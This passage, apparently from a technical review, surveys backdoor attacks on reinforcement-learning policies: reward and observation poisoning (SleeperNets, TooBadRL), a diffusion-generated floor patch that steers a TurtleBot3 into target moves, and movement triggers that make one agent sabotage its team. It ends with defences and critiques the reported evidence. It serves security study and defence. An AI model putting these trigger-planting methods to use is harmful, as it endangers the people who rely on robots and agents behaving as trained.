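Hindsight helps an attacker account for later rewards that would otherwise outweigh the planted ones. Suppose steering round an obstacle leads to later rewards worth 10, while driving on hits it and ends the episode. With fixed rewards of +1 for driving on and −1 for steering away, driving on is worth 1 and steering away is worth −1 + 10 = 9, so the policy still learns to steer away. An attacker who knows about the later 10 can set a reward that cancels it. *SleeperNets* claims to prove that its attack succeeds and stays hidden in the limit, and reports tests in robot navigation, video games, driving and stock trading.

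*TooBadRL* deals with the trigger itself. It reports that when the attack began at the start of training on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the policy never learned its normal task. The program therefore compares recent scores with earlier ones and starts the attack only when a statistical test no longer finds a significant change.

The program then uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit, to choose which variable in the observation to alter. Suppose altering variable 1 alone raises the probability of the target action by 0.3, altering variable 2 alone raises it by 0.1, and altering both raises it by 0.6. Variable 1 adds 0.3 if it is altered first and 0.5 if it is altered second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Variable 2 adds 0.1 if first and 0.3 if second, so its value is 0.2. The program picks variable 1 and uses gradients to find the most effective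 value to give it.

With one common training algorithm, the attack succeeded in over 97% of cases on four tasks, including Hopper. But the observation in these tasks is a short list of numbers, such as angles and speeds, so to set off the trigger the attacker has to make a sensor output a particular value rather than leave a printed square on the floor.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When |
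|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL | A 3-by-3 square in the frame, the reward and sometimes the action | At regular intervals during play |
| BadRL | Selected parts of the observation | In the states that matter most to training |
| SleeperNets | Observations and rewards | After an episode ends, before the policy learns from it |
| TooBadRL | A chosen variable, set to an optimised value, and the reward or action | Once normal performance has levelled off |

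Nearly all of these attacks assume a lot of access. *BAFFLE* (2022) points out that attacks on policies that learn by acting often assume the attacker controls the environment or the training process. It instead attacks policies that learn from a fixed set of recordings, where an attacker only has to contribute some of the data.

### A printed square on the floor

Huang's team tested whether backdoors in policies would work on a physical robot. They used a TurtleBot3 Burger, a small wheeled robot common in research, which had to drive to a goal without hitting obstacles. Its policy receives a camera image reduced to 84 by 84 pixels and 36 distances measured by LiDAR, which scans the surroundings with a laser. The attacker can change the image by putting a printed patch on the floor, but the LiDAR readings stay correct.

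Before the robot acts on the policy's commands, control software limits its speed, smooths its movements and uses its own LiDAR data to try to prevent collisions. The team left this software on in all the tests with the real robot and counted an attack as successful only if the robot performed the target behaviour, which was turning left, turning right, driving straight at the obstacle or stopping, depending on the test.

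The team calls its method DGBA, for diffusion-guided backdoor attack. It starts from an honest policy trained in a simulator and retrains it as follows:

1. The simulated robot drives for a while, and the program computes the advantage at every step.
2. The program picks the 5% of steps with the largest advantages, whether positive or negative.
3. An image generator produces a patch for each of these steps, based on what the camera recorded there.
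4. The program varies the patch at random and pastes it over a 16-by-16 area in the lower part of the image, about 3.6% of the picture.
5. The policy learns from the altered and unaltered steps together, and the process repeats.

The program would alter ten steps in a batch of 200. It picks steps with large advantages because a step's effect on the policy is proportional to its advantage.

The generator is a diffusion model. To train it, the program mixes a patch p₀ with random noise ε,

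pₖ = √ᾱ p₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) ε

and the generator learns to estimate the noise from the mixture and the camera image. With ᾱ = 0.64, the mixture is 0.8 times the patch plus 0.6 times the noise. After training, the generator starts from fresh noise each time, so each patch comes out slightly different.

For the real-world tests, the team generated one patch, printed it and put it on the floor in front of an obstacle. They compared their method with three earlier attacks that altered the same share of the training steps and used the same random changes. The table gives results for two training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, which both limit how much the policy can change in a single update.

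| Attack | PPO: reached the goal, no patch | PPO: target behaviour, patch present | TRPO: reached the goal, no patch | TRPO: target behaviour, patch present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

The lead over BadRL looks large, at 26.5 points with PPO and 29.8 with TRPO, but the paper does not state the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate how much of it might be due to chance.

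A second weakness is that the honest policy was not tested with the patch on the floor, hence the dashes in the first row. An honest robot has to turn one way or the other to get round an obstacle, so it will sometimes do what the attacker wanted anyway, and that test would have shown how often. The rate is probably low, since even with a backdoor the SleeperNets policies produced the target behaviour in only 12% to 21% of runs.

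Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results of the earlier attacks largely to the control software, which weakens abnormal commands. The table cannot confirm this because the software was always on, and printing, lighting and a moving camera were also affecting the earlier triggers for the first time. A run with the software switched off, at low speed and with soft obstacles, would have separated the two explanations. The software is still not a sufficient defence, because in one demonstration the robot drove straight into the obstacle even though its LiDAR was working normally.

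The attacker also needs more access than the paper's threat model allows, which is limited to changing a small part of the training data. Pasting a patch into a recorded step would, by itself, teach the policy to connect the patch with whatever the robot had done at that step. The method therefore adds a term to the policy's training objective that favours the target behaviour when the patch is present. Only someone who runs the training, or has tampered with its code, could add this term.

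### Many patches in training, one on the floor

The team removed parts of the method one at a time, using PPO.

| Version | Reached the goal, no patch | Target behaviour, patch present |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, 5% of steps | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| One fixed patch throughout | 86.0% | 43.4% |
| No random changes to the patch | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |
| Full method, 10% of steps | 87.3% | 88.7% |
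| Full method, 15% of steps | 81.6% | 89.4% |

Replacing the generator with one fixed patch did the most damage. Huang and colleagues explain the benefit of varied patches partly by an argument about variance: averaging over many triggers makes the attack's effect steadier. Let s(p, c) be the success rate of patch p under conditions c, such as a certain light and angle. The mathematics guarantees that

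Var over c of ( average over p of s(p, c) ) ≤ average over p of ( Var over c of s(p, c) )

So the averaged effect varies no more than a typical single patch does, though it can vary more than the steadiest one. Suppose bright and dim light are equally common. Patch A works 80% of the time in both, while patch B always works in bright light and never in dim light. The variance is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. The average of the two patches works 90% of the time in bright light and 40% in dim light, a variance of 0.0625. That is below 0.125, the mean of the two variances, as the formula requires. But an attacker would do better to print A, which is steadier than the average and works more often, at 80% compared with 65%.

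In any case, the robot only ever encounters the particular patch on the floor, with that patch's own variance, and never an average of patches.

A simpler explanation is that a policy trained on many versions of a trigger learns to respond to a family of similar patterns, which may include a faded or tilted print. Training pictures are usually varied for this reason, and the drop from 83.5% to 43.4% fits the explanation. The evidence would be stronger if Huang's team had compared the generator with the best of several fixed patches instead of a single one, since a bold, simple pattern might have closed part of the gap.

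The generator's training loss, as published, measures only how well it estimates noise. Nothing in that loss would make the generator favour patches that get past the control software, although the paper claims that it comes to do so. More likely, the policy learns to respond to whatever the generator produces.

The random change meant to imitate different distances is also not very realistic. The program enlarges or shrinks the patch and then returns it to 16 by 16 pixels, which can blur it but never makes it take up more of the picture. A real patch looks larger and moves down the image as the robot approaches. The attack succeeded anyway, perhaps because the robot needs to react only while the patch is roughly where it was in training.

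### Triggers without a printed pattern

Vision-language-action models face the risk that Gu's team described for downloaded networks, because developers often start from a published model and train it further, as they did to make OpenVLA-OFT from OpenVLA. The trigger could be a physical object instead of a printed pattern. If the training recordings pair a red mug on the table with the wrong movement, the robot may repeat that movement whenever a red mug is in view.

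An object has practical advantages over a patch as a trigger. The attacker can record the real object from many angles instead of simulating its shadows and its appearance from the side. It also looks normal in a kitchen or a workshop. However, a common object may set off the backdoor by accident while the user is still testing the robot, and a rare one may attract attention.

The trigger can even be a movement. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent in a competitive game activates the backdoor with a sequence of actions. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar trigger against a team of cooperating agents, only one of which has the backdoor. In one example from the strategy game StarCraft, the attacker's unit moves to and fro near that agent over five time steps, with no single frame looking wrong, and the agent then starts to sabotage its team. Fang's team argues that anomaly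 detectors can easily spot a fixed visual trigger followed at once by a strange action.

### Looking for a backdoor

Some defences inspect the training data. One method groups the examples by the activity they cause in the network's last layer, in the hope that the poisoned ones will form a separate group. Kiourti and colleagues tried this on their Breakout policy, and it failed. When 0.025% of the frames were altered, the altered frames were too few to form a group, and even at 10% they were grouped with clean frames. Users who buy a finished model also seldom have its training data. InfrectroRL, an attack described in *Plan2Cleanse*, changes a trained policy's weights directly, so it leaves no poisoned data to find.

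Searching the finished model for a trigger, as *Neural Cleanse* does, avoids that problem but requires a guess about what the trigger looks like. Wang, Mei and colleagues show in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image. The search also has to try each possible output in turn, and a robot that outputs speeds has no list of outputs to try. Kiourti's team predicted in 2019 that backdoors in policies of this kind, which include the TurtleBot3 policy, would require entirely new defences.

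Further training on clean data takes little compute, but it may not fully remove a backdoor. It only weakened the trigger in Gu's road-sign network, and *BACKDOORL* reports that fine-tuning could not completely remove its backdoor either.

The alternative is to protect the system while it runs. PatchCleanser's guarantee covers small planted triggers as well as patches, but only for classifiers, so it cannot protect a policy that outputs speeds. *Plan2Cleanse* proposes a defence for policies already in use. The defence is based on Monte Carlo planning, which estimates the consequences of actions by simulating many possible futures.
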